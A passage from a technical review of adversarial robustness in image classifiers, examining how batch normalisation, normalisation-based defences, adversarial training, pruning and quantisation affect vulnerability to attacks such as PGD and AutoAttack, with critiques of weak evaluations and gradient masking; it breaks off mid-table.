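A more recent theorem gives the idea of amplification a firmer basis. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, studied the input Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. They proved that for every depth m there is a batch-normalised network whose constant is at least

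C · e^(rm)

where C and r are positive numbers that do not depend on m. The weights in each layer are orthogonal, which means that they only rotate or reflect the signals and cannot lengthen them. The network needs no nonlinear units either, so the growth must come from normalisation.

The input in the theorem is a whole batch, written as a matrix with one row per image and one column per feature. Normalisation divides each column by its length. (Soleymani and colleagues leave out the subtraction of the mean at first, then extend the proof to include it.)

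A batch of two images with two features shows how the growth happens. Each feature can be represented by an arrow of length 1 whose coordinates are proportional to its values on the two images. If the arrows a and b point in almost the same direction, a layer that rotates by 30 degrees replaces them with 0.87a + 0.5b and 0.87b − 0.5a. In the second, a and b largely cancel, leaving a length of only about 0.37. Normalisation stretches this arrow back to length 1, which also magnifies the small difference between a and b, so the angle between the two features doubles.

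If every layer does this, an angle of a millionth of a radian grows to about 46 degrees after 20 layers. But if a and b are identical, the two features stay identical at every layer. So two batches that start about a millionth apart end up far apart.

The proof uses the same mechanism for larger matrices. A matrix has low rank when some of its columns are combinations of the others, as when two features are identical. A tiny change to such a matrix can add a missing direction, which normalisation then enlarges layer by layer. Without that change, the matrix never gains the direction. Soleymani and colleagues also showed that a linear classifier placed on top of such a network can change its answer after an exponentially small change to the input, even if its original answer was far from the decision boundary.

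The theorem describes a worst case. In measurements on networks with weights chosen to produce this growth, specially constructed pairs of inputs separated exponentially with depth, but the ratio for random pairs of nearby inputs stayed almost flat. The result for random pairs is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker looks for the worst direction. But training does not choose weights to maximise this growth, and the theorem does not show how close trained networks come to this maximum.

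Soleymani and colleagues looked for the effect in trained networks by adding different kinds of noise with equal energy to images. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels, which is usually close to low rank. Independent noise on every pixel adds new directions to this matrix, while another kind only changes the strength of existing ones. A 56-layer CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation was much more robust to the second kind. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, normalised networks often stayed accurate under weak noise but failed abruptly as it grew stronger, while matched networks without batch normalisation tended to decline gradually.

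These experiments only loosely test the theorem. The theorem's matrix holds a batch of images and their features, while the experiments treat the pixels of a single image as the matrix. Noise that shifts whole rows or columns of pixels also did a lot of damage, although it can raise an image's rank by at most one and often left the measured rank unchanged or lower. Because the noise was random, the experiments do not measure resistance to an attacker.

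### What changes at test time?

The theorem relies on statistics that the network recomputes for each batch. At test time the network uses stored statistics, so μ and σ no longer depend on the input, and the layer multiplies each unit by a fixed number, γ/√(σ² + c), and adds another. Developers can fold both numbers into the weights of the preceding layer. Every batch-normalised network is therefore equivalent at test time to one without normalisation, and it does not perform the division by a changing length that the theorem depends on.

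A fixed network can still amplify small changes if its stored multipliers are large. In the two-feature example, if the network stored its statistics from a batch in which a and b were almost identical, each layer would keep a multiplier of between 2 and 2.7 for the feature that nearly cancels. The 20 fixed layers together would then magnify a difference between a and b roughly a million times. If a and b had been at right angles in the stored batch, every multiplier would be 1 and the network would magnify nothing. How far the theorem applies at test time depends on the statistics stored during real training. That question is still open, because Soleymani and colleagues measured the exponential growth only with constructed weights.

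Because of this equivalence, a network without batch normalisation could have exactly the same weaknesses with the right weights. Batch normalisation must therefore do its harm by leading training to different weights.

### Predictive but fragile features

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argue that weights learned with batch normalisation rely more on fragile features. Such features predict the label on clean images, but an attacker can easily reverse them, like the weak features in the example of Tsipras and others. This would explain why clean accuracy rises as robust accuracy falls. In one comparison, batch normalisation raised a 50-layer network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 95.6%, but lowered its accuracy under an l2 attack of size 0.25 from 29.2% to 9.2%.

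Their best evidence comes from altered training sets. In one set, only fragile features predicted the label. An 18-layer network without batch normalisation never did better than random guessing, while the same network with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another set, the robust features of each image pointed to one class and the fragile features to a different one. The normalised network first relied on the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them, then switched to the fragile ones. Without batch normalisation, the network relied on the robust features throughout.

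Benz and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes direction when a little noise is added to the image. During ordinary training, it changed more in networks with batch normalisation than in those without. Easier training alone does not explain this, because shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer, also make deep networks easier to train but had little effect on this measure by the end of training.

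The explanation fits the results of Galloway and colleagues, including those from the network with a single normalisation layer. It is also consistent with an experiment in Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*. Adversarially training only the batch-normalisation layers of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network made it moderately robust, but doing the same to a network with random weights gave no meaningful robustness. Much of an ordinary network's fragility may therefore come from how strongly it weights its features, which these layers can adjust.

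Benz and colleagues do not explain why batch normalisation favours fragile features. They regard this as much the same question as why it speeds up training, which is also unsettled. One plausible explanation is that batch normalisation amplifies faint signals, but their experiments do not test this directly.

### Do attacks make the stored statistics wrong?

In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) attribute the vulnerability of batch-normalised networks to the averages that each batch normalisation layer stores during training. These averages come from clean images, but adversarial images shift the distribution of signals inside the network, so the layer subtracts the wrong mean and divides by the wrong standard deviation.

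To test this, they kept the weights of trained networks and replaced the stored statistics with those of the attacked batch. Under PGD with perturbations of up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the accuracy of a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation limit, the accuracy of an 18-layer network under attack rose from 4.4% to 19.0%.

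These gains may partly reflect a weak attack. Changing the statistics changes the network, so an attacker should recompute the gradients through the changed network. Awais and colleagues do not make clear whether they did this. If they reused adversarial images made for the original network, they tested only a transfer attack.

Other normalisation methods offer a better test. Layer, group and instance normalisation compute their statistics from each image separately, over different sets of units, and store nothing. If stale statistics were the main problem, these methods should be about as robust as no normalisation. Benz and colleagues compared them under PGD with an l2 budget of 0.25:

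| Robust accuracy | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 16-layer VGG | 62.24% | 52.90% | 59.55% | 59.50% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 50-layer ResNet | 29.24% | 9.15% | 7.24% | 6.43% | 10.80% |
| ImageNet, 50-layer ResNet | 28.00% | 19.50% | 17.38% | 20.34% | 13.65% |

Every normalisation method reduced robustness, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet layer normalisation reduced it slightly more than batch normalisation did. In Awais and colleagues' 20-layer network, however, layer normalisation scored 30.1% and batch normalisation 23.8%. Stored statistics might explain some of the lost robustness in that network, but they cannot explain the losses from methods that store none.

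Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, also found that attacked images shifted the batch normalisation statistics about as much as random noise of the same size. Since such noise fools far fewer networks than an attack does, the size of the shift cannot explain why attacks work.

They also trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network on clean and attacked images together, with separate statistics for each kind but a shared scale and shift. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.95% with the clean statistics and 42.96% with the attacked ones. When they shared the statistics and separated the scale and shift instead, accuracy was 0.04% with the clean set and 44.63% with the attacked set. At 16/255, the choice of statistics mattered (0.00% against 10.64%), but less than the choice of scale and shift (0.00% against 23.43%). Unlike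 these networks, most of those that Awais and colleagues tested were not trained on attacked images. Even so, the results suggest that the learned scale and shift matter much more than the statistics.

### Does the harm survive adversarial training?

When Benz and colleagues trained an 18-layer network only on attacked CIFAR-10 images, batch normalisation had no visible effect on its robust accuracy. This fits their explanation, because adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile features whether or not the network has normalisation layers.

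Training on a mix of clean and attacked images is riskier. With one shared set of batch-normalisation layers, the 18-layer network of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues scored 49.75% under ten-step PGD at 8/255 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. Using separate layers for clean and attacked images raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 46.19%. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes omitting the layers altogether.

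## Can a different use of normalisation make networks more robust?

Changing how a network normalises its signals can help adversarial training, especially when developers train on clean and attacked images together. The evidence that it works as a defence on its own is much weaker. Several researchers have reported large gains without adversarial training, but they tested their networks with attacks too weak to rule out gradient masking.

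### Changing the statistics

Awais and colleagues, who blamed batch normalisation's stored averages for its fragility, designed a replacement called RobustNorm. It subtracts the mean as before, but divides by a power of the range instead of by the standard deviation:

ĥ = (h − μ) / rᵖ

Here r is the difference between the largest and smallest values in the batch, and the power p is 0.2 in their experiments. They chose the range because it needs no stored average and strongly suppresses outliers. The small power may matter more, because it makes RobustNorm amplify weak signals much less than batch normalisation does. If a signal has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a range of 0.3, batch normalisation multiplies it by 20 and RobustNorm by 1.27, before any learned scale.

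At test time, RobustNorm takes the range from the batch it is classifying, so the prediction for one image depends partly on the other images in the batch. In a 38-layer CIFAR-10 network, RobustNorm raised accuracy under PGD from 20.8% to 72.3%. In an 18-layer ImageNet network, it raised accuracy from 4.4% to 20.5%, but ordinary batch normalisation scored 19.0% when it also used the attacked batch's statistics. Nearly all of the ImageNet gain may come from using that batch's statistics rather than from the new formula.

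The CIFAR-10 figure is suspiciously high for a network trained only on clean images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, cut the RobustNorm network's accuracy to 29.2%, 43 points below its PGD score. The batch-normalised network fell only eight points, to 12.7%. This attack has no fixed budget, so its results are not directly comparable with PGD's, but one would expect a large drop if the gradients of the cross-entropy loss had vanished. Awais and colleagues tried neither AutoAttack nor an attack designed for RobustNorm.

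In *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Lo and Patel (2024) take the normalisation statistics from a second network. A classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and a frozen network trained on ImageNet both process the same image. After each block of layers, the defence rescales the classifier's features to match the mean and standard deviation of the second network's features. Lo and Patel expect the second network's statistics to stay fairly clean because the attacker is mainly trying to fool the classifier.

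| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Five-step PGD | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4% | 0.0% | 2 |
| Statistics from a second network | 87.5% | 31.5% | 3 |
| PGD training | 83.3% | 51.6% | 12 |

The attack had full access to both networks, but it took only five steps and was not specifically designed to disturb the second network. An adaptive attacker could add a loss term that pushes the second network's statistics towards those of another class. Lo and Patel argue that their defence cannot obscure its gradients because every part of it is differentiable, but logit squeezing is also fully differentiable and still misled PGD in tests by Mosbach and colleagues.

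The defence's advantage on video is more interesting. When an attacker could cover 10% of each frame with an adversarial sticker, the defence scored 24.4%, while a network adversarially trained on faint changes scored 13.6%. This result is plausible because adversarial training often protects poorly against attacks it did not train on, but it also needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization in the Presence of Adversarial Attacks*, try to estimate batch normalisation's statistics more accurately. They build on James and Stein's 1961 result that, when someone estimates three or more means at once from normally distributed data, shrinking all the estimates towards zero lowers their total expected squared error. The new layer shrinks the channel means in this way and increases each channel's variance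 by a small multiple of the geometric mean of all the variances.

With batches of 64 images, the method raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a PGD attack from 0.19% to 32.05%, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). But the attack took five steps of 1/255, so it could move each pixel value at most 5/255 from its starting value and could not search the whole budget. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack.

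The theory doesn't explain the gain either. It treats the attack as zero-mean random noise, independent of the data, whereas an attacker chooses each change to suit the image. The proof for the means also wrongly assumes that the average of 1/x is at most 1 divided by the average of x, when for positive numbers it is at least that. Finally, the correction to the variance is tiny. A batch of 32 images with 32 by 32 feature maps gives 32,768 values per channel, for which the formula allows a correction of at most about 0.012% of the geometric mean. This barely changes the layer's multiplier unless the channel's variance is thousands of times smaller than is typical.

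### Limiting how much each layer amplifies

Developers can also normalise the weights. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can increase the l2 norm of a change to the layer's input. After this division, the layer can no longer increase the l2 norm of any change.

The bounds for successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change could together magnify it up to 1,024 times. Normalising each layer to a bound of 1 prevents this, and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, don't lengthen changes either. If every layer has a bound of 1, a change of l2 length ε moves the gap between two logits by at most √2 · ε. A correctly classified image is therefore provably safe from such changes if the gap between its top two logits is larger than that. On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity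 budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of up to 1.74, so the gap would have to exceed 2.46.

Dividing the weights of a trained network does not make it more robust, because the logits shrink along with the gradients. Suppose a layer computes one logit as 3 times one feature and another as 1 times a second feature. If the features are 0.5 and 0.9, the logits are 1.5 and 0.9.

| | Logits | Logit gap | Length of the gap's gradient | Smallest change that closes the gap |
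|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1.5 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.16 | 0.19 |
| Divided by 3 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.19 |

The largest singular value is 3, so spectral normalisation divides everything by 3. The gap and its gradient both shrink by the same factor, so the attacker needs the same change as before. Any benefit must come from training under the constraint, which favours weights that produce wide gaps without large amplification.

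*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) presents FastClip, which reduces only the singular values above a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, it would change the 3 in the example to 1 and leave the other value unchanged. The logits would become 0.5 and 0.9, reversing the prediction. Clipping therefore changes what the network computes, so FastClip clips every 100 training steps, giving the other weights time to adapt.

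Batch normalisation can undo the bound. If spectral normalisation makes a layer's outputs ten times smaller, their standard deviation also becomes ten times smaller. A batch-normalisation layer placed after it divides by that standard deviation and restores the original size. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny saw this compensation in practice, as the batch-normalisation layers amplified more when the limit on the preceding layers was tighter. The effect on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network was large:

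| Network | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped, with batch normalisation | 94.77% | 22.15% |
| Clipped, with batch normalisation | 95.28% | 24.48% |
| Clipped, without batch normalisation | 92.08% | 41.37% |

The perturbation budget appears to be 0.02, or about 5/255. Clipping added only about two points with the batch-normalisation layers in place. Removing them added another 17, but the comparison lacks an unclipped network without batch normalisation. Removing these layers usually makes ordinarily trained networks harder to fool, so clipping may account for only part of the gain. The figures also need to be checked with AutoAttack, although clipping limits the size of the logits, which makes vanishing cross-entropy gradients less likely.

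Removing batch normalisation isn't always practical. A more complex network, DLA, did not train without it at the default settings, and clipping with the layers in place raised its accuracy under PGD by less than a percentage point. Clipping the batch-normalisation layers separately to a bound of 1 constrained the networks too tightly and lowered their clean accuracy. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny got better results by clipping each convolution and its batch-normalisation layer as one unit, because only their combined amplification matters.

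Tighter limits made individual networks harder to fool, but also let adversarial examples transfer more easily from one network to another, probably because the constraint made the networks more alike. This reduces the benefit of having several networks vote.

### Separate layers for clean and attacked images

Some developers train on clean and attacked images together to preserve clean accuracy. Each batch-normalisation layer then uses one mean and one variance for both groups. If a unit's average is 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, the layer will store a mean of about 0.5, which is wrong for both.

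Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested this on ImageNet with a 152-layer network and a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual size. They gave clean and attacked images separate batch-normalisation layers but shared all other weights. They also tried group normalisation, which normalises each image on its own and so never mixes clean and attacked images. The results below for separate layers use the layers for attacked images.

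| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | Shared batch | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Clean and attacked | Separate batch | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked | Group | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Attacked only | Batch | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

The network with shared layers looks the most robust under a ten-step attack but is by far the least robust under 2,000 steps. Weakening the attack used in training from 30 steps to five reduced its accuracy under 2,000 steps to 0.0%, while the network with separate layers still scored 31.2%.

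The attacks in these tests aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class out of 1,000. An attacker who accepts any wrong class would succeed more easily, so the figures overstate robustness by the usual standard. The ranking of the four networks is more trustworthy, because three of them lost little accuracy when the attack increased from 500 to 2,000 steps.

Separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images require a choice between the two sets at test time, when nobody knows whether an image has been attacked. With the layers for clean images, the same network classified about 79% of clean images correctly, but it resists attacks only with the other set. Group normalisation avoids this choice. A network using it was also five percentage points more accurate on clean images than one trained only on attacked images, with almost the same robustness.

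Mixed statistics cannot fully explain why shared layers fail. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a network that shared its statistics but not its learned scale and shift was far more robust under AutoAttack than one that shared everything. The attack budget was 8/255, at which Xie and Yuille had found that shared layers remained robust on ImageNet. Shared layers can therefore fail without a large budget, and a developer who mixes clean and attacked images should always test with a strong attack.

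Which statistics the normalisation layers use during training can matter too. Xie and Yuille switched from the current batch's statistics to the stored ones for the last ten epochs, which raised the accuracy of the network trained only on attacked images from 39.2% to 42.2%. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues made the same switch only while generating the training attacks, which changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point.

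### Removing batch normalisation from adversarial training

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* takes a simpler approach to the mixture problem by removing the batch-normalisation layers. Its method, NoFrost, trains on clean and attacked images with equal weight, and standardises the weights of each unit to keep the signals at a steady scale. This standardisation does not depend on which images are in the batch, so it does not mix the statistics of clean and attacked images.

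The paper's abstract reports 74.06% clean accuracy and 23.56% accuracy under PGD for a 50-layer ImageNet network at 8/255, compared with 59.28% and 13.57% for a network with batch normalisation. The paper's tables give 22.45% under PGD instead of 23.56%, and they also include stronger attacks:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Two-attack AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
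| Batch normalisation, clean and attacked | 59.28% | 13.57% | 7.80% | 6.23% |
| Batch normalisation, TRADES | 49.25% | 14.80% | 9.20% | 6.66% |
| NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 11.96% | 9.36% |

The last column uses only the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, so the full set might lower the figures further. NoFrost's lead over the same training with batch normalisation shrinks from nine points under PGD to three under these attacks. Its lead of almost 15 points in clean accuracy is more impressive and doesn't depend on the choice of attack. No network in the table is very robust, partly because 8/255 is twice the usual ImageNet budget.

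The robustness comes from adversarial training, not from the architecture. The same kind of network trained only on clean images had an accuracy of 75.02% without an attack and 0.00% under PGD. Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which also avoids mixing statistics across images, helped much less than NoFrost. In a 26-layer network trained on clean and attacked images, instance normalisation raised clean accuracy from 52.65% to 56.78% and accuracy under PGD from 10.55% to 11.06%, while NoFrost reached 70.13% and 12.24%. Avoiding mixed statistics therefore seems to explain only a small part of NoFrost's improvement.

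NoFrost also did better than separate batch-normalisation layers. The researchers ran each image through both sets and averaged the logits, varying the weight given to each set. The 26-layer network with separate layers had 13 points lower clean accuracy than NoFrost when it was equally robust, and no robustness to Auto-PGD when its clean accuracy was roughly the same.

The main comparison somewhat favours NoFrost, because batch normalisation causes the most trouble when networks train on a mixture of clean and attacked images. But NoFrost also beat the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, which trains only on attacked images. At 4/255, NoFrost had 66.05% clean accuracy and 36.05% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.45% and 31.67% for the one-step method. A stronger test would compare NoFrost with multi-step training on attacked images alone and evaluate both with the full AutoAttack.

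### Training only the batch-normalisation layers

Batch-normalisation layers hold very few of a network's weights. Walter and colleagues trained a whole 20-layer CIFAR-10 network on clean images, then froze everything except parts of these layers and continued with ten-step adversarial training at 8/255. They tested the network on 1,000 images with AutoAttack.

| What adversarial training changed | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
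|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Stored statistics only | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| Scale and shift only | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| The same, plus the first and last layers | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| All weights, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Updating only the normalisation statistics on attacked images gave the network no robustness, which is further evidence against defences that only correct the statistics. Learning a new scale and shift as well gave it about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training. The average scale fell in most layers, and Walter and colleagues suggest that the network had partly switched off its fragile features.

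The tuned network is less accurate on clean images and less robust than the fully trained one, and each training step still requires a ten-step attack. The method also may not work on harder problems. When Xie and Yuille tuned only the batch-normalisation layers of an ordinarily trained ImageNet network on attacked images, its accuracy under their 2,000-step attack at 16/255 was 0%. They had more success in the other direction, raising clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73% by tuning the same layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images. Features learned from attacked images are evidently useful for clean ones too, but a new scale and shift may not be enough to make features learned only from clean images robust.

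## Does pruning or quantising a network make it harder to fool?

Compressing an ordinarily trained network gives it little or no protection against strong attacks. Moderate pruning has helped a little in some tests, mostly against weak attacks, while heavy pruning tends to make networks easier to fool. Some heavily quantised networks looked robust mainly because quantisation masked their gradients.

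Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least to its output. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, which saves more time on ordinary hardware. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, cite earlier work that removed over 90% of a network's connections without losing accuracy. Quantisation keeps the weights but stores them with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Developers can also quantise activations, the signals that pass between layers. In the extreme case, a binarised network, every weight is +1 or −1, and sometimes every activation is too.

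Compression seemed promising for several reasons. The effects of an attack's tiny pixel changes add up along many paths to the logits, and a pruned network has fewer paths. A smaller network may also learn a simpler function, with fewer quirks for an attacker to exploit. Rounding the activations might erase small changes. But removing weights can shrink the logit gap as well as the gradients, so pruning helps only if the gradients shrink more.

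### Rounding can erase a change or enlarge it

Suppose a layer rounds each activation to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so the boundary between rounding to 0 and rounding to 0.25 is 0.125. If an attack moves an activation from 0.10 to 0.12, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. If it moves an activation from 0.12 to 0.13, the rounded value goes from 0 to 0.25, which makes the change 25 times larger.

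If activations were spread evenly, a change of 0.01 would cross a rounding boundary one time in 25 and become a change of 0.25, so the average change would stay at 0.01. But many units output exactly zero, which is 0.125 from the nearest boundary. At those units, rounding erases any smaller change and turns a change of 0.13 into one of 0.25. Rounding can therefore weaken a small perturbation and strengthen a large one.

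In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) compared a WideResNet's activations after the first layer on 128 CIFAR-10 images and on adversarial copies of them, with and without rounding the activations to 3 bits. Rounding brought the clean and adversarial activations closer together at small perturbation budgets, but pushed them further apart at budgets above 3/255. The perturbation also grew from layer to layer, which they call error amplification. A change small enough for rounding to erase in an early layer can therefore become too large to erase in a later one.

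They then measured accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. The right-hand column is for their own defence, explained below.

| Activation precision | Clean accuracy, ordinary | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

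Ordinary quantisation to 5 bits hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by nine points. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) summarises the work as showing that quantised networks are more robust to small perturbations and less robust to large ones. The evidence for small perturbations is weaker because it comes from the size of the changes inside the network rather than its accuracy.

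### Defensive quantisation

Lin and colleagues' remedy, defensive quantisation, tries to keep perturbations small enough for rounding to erase. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers' weight matrices W, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles. All the singular values of W are then 1, so the layer cannot enlarge a change in its input. Spectral normalisation has the same aim.

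Most of the improvement in the table comes from the penalty. It raised the full-precision network's accuracy by almost ten points, and rounding added at most 2.7 more. The gains also nearly vanish under a stronger attack. With PGD at 2/255, a 1-bit network with the defence scored 62% and an ordinary full-precision network 56%, but at 8/255 the scores were 4% and 1%.

Lin and colleagues write that their method consistently improves robustness to black-box attacks, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this. When they transferred PGD examples from another network at 8/255, the defence lowered accuracy from 64% to 50%. The batch normalisation in each block of layers may weaken the defence, because it can undo the limit on the weights. The defence did better when combined with adversarial training.

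### Compressing the image instead

Developers can also compress the image before classifying it, with JPEG or with feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image. Feature squeezing can also flag an image as suspicious if squeezing changes the network's answer. Lin and colleagues tested feature squeezing with 5-bit colour, whose levels are about 8/255 apart, so an attack at 8/255 can push almost any value to the next level. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 56% to 64% at 2/255, but only from 1% to 2% at 8/255. Adaptive attacks have defeated such defences more thoroughly. An attacker can compress the image as usual when running the network, then ignore the compression step when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke defences based on JPEG and reduced colour depth this way in 2018.

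### Binarised networks and gradient masking

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) reported in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that binarised networks, a compressed form of neural network, resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks and did no worse in the worst case. They also warned that some binarised networks masked their gradients, much like defensive distillation, an earlier defence based on softened labels. Choosing one layer's weights at random sharply weakened multi-step attacks, but randomness can also mask gradients.

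Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, showed that the apparent robustness of quantised networks can be misleading. They attacked binarised CIFAR-10 networks using 20-step PGD at 8/255. Attacks transferred from a full-precision network succeeded more often than white-box attacks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Gupta and Ajanthan traced this to vanishing gradients, which occur when the logits are very far apart.

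Their fix multiplies all the logits by one positive constant. They choose the constant so that the network preserves the size of small changes on average, then reduce it if the correct class would still get a probability above 99%.

| Network and what is binarised | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
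| VGG-16, weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Even with 20 restarts, the attack left the last network with 59% accuracy, but rescaling the logits reduced this to almost zero. Stronger standard attacks can also miss the problem. Against the ResNet-18 with binarised weights and activations, Auto-PGD with a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits left 6.32% accuracy, and Square Attack left 21.45%.

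Rounding the activations also hinders attackers, because it turns the loss into a step function, with sudden jumps between flat regions. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, separated this effect from that of quantising the weights. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 1 to 4 bits and attacked them with perturbations of about 8/255. When only the weights were quantised, accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack was 6% to 8%, about the same as the full-precision network's 7%. When both weights and activations were binarised, accuracy was 66% under the same attack but only 11% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. This network's clean accuracy was 79%, ten points lower than the full-precision network's.

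Attacks that use no gradients can fail on such a staircase too. One called ZOO estimates slopes by nudging a single pixel value at a time. The estimated slope is zero unless the nudge crosses a rounding boundary, in which case it is enormous. ZOO reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to zero but left the fully quantised networks with 56% to 83%. Another gradient-free attack, SPSA, works better with noisy slopes. It cut accuracy to 16% on the fully binarised network and to zero on those with 2 to 4 bits.

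Gupta and Ajanthan found masking in networks where only the weights were binarised. Bernhard and colleagues did not, probably because they left the input and last layers at full precision. When Gupta and Ajanthan tested similar ImageNet networks, which also had extra scaling factors in their layers, the masking disappeared and ordinary PGD succeeded completely.

### Do attacks transfer between full and compressed networks?

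A developer may publish a full network and put a compressed copy on phones. If attacks transfer between the two networks, an attacker can prepare adversarial examples on the public version without access to the compressed copy.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that attacks computed on full networks affected the pruned versions about as much as the originals. According to *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), an early study of pruning and quantisation also found that attacks transferred in both directions between full and compressed networks. The success rate varied with the network, the attack and the compression method, and stronger compression made transfer only slightly harder.

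Other tests found much weaker transfer. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) studied universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. These transferred only to a limited extent between full and pruned networks, and the results differed between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Bernhard and colleagues found that most attacks transferred poorly between full-precision and quantised networks, and that the networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to each other. Rounding also hinders transfer, because it can map a clean value and its attacked version to the same level in one network but not in another.

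How the networks were made may explain part of the disagreement. A pruned copy starts from the full network's weights, so it probably inherits many of the full network's weaknesses. Bernhard and colleagues quantised their networks during training instead of rounding a finished network, and networks trained separately can have different gradients even at the same precision. So their results are a poor guide to rounding after training, which is common on phones.

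Bernhard and colleagues also tried to use the poor transfer as a defence. Five networks of different precision voted on each image, and the system gave an answer only if at least four agreed, or all five on SVHN. It gave an answer for 87% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it rejected or correctly classified 60% of Carlini–Wagner examples made on the full-precision network, but only 44% of those from the multi-step gradient attack. They acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the system works.

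### Moderate and extreme pruning

Guo and colleagues give the best-known evidence that pruning helps. For a linear classifier, they derived a limit on l-infinity robustness that rises as the sum of the absolute weights falls. This sum is the l1 norm of the gradient, which also appears in the formula for the smallest successful budget. On MNIST, pruned linear classifiers resisted l-infinity attacks better, but not l2 attacks. For deep networks, they proved that removing weights at random lowers a bound on how fast the logit gap can change. The proof doesn't cover how much the gap shrinks, so the case for pruning depends on the experiments.

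In those experiments, they repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the network. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, robustness rose with moderate pruning and then fell, sometimes before clean accuracy did. They also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks from an earlier pruning paper. Removing 99% of a convolutional network's weights lowered its accuracy under FGSM from 78.9% to 67.9%. It also reduced the average l2 change needed to fool the network, as estimated by the DeepFool attack, from 2.72 to 1.74. A fully connected network with 98% of its weights removed did better than the unpruned version under FGSM (38.2% against 26.6%) but worse under DeepFool (1.11 against 1.39).

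They saw a similar rise and fall when they penalised activations during training, so that more units feeding the last layer output zero:

| MNIST network | Inactive units | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | l2 change needed |
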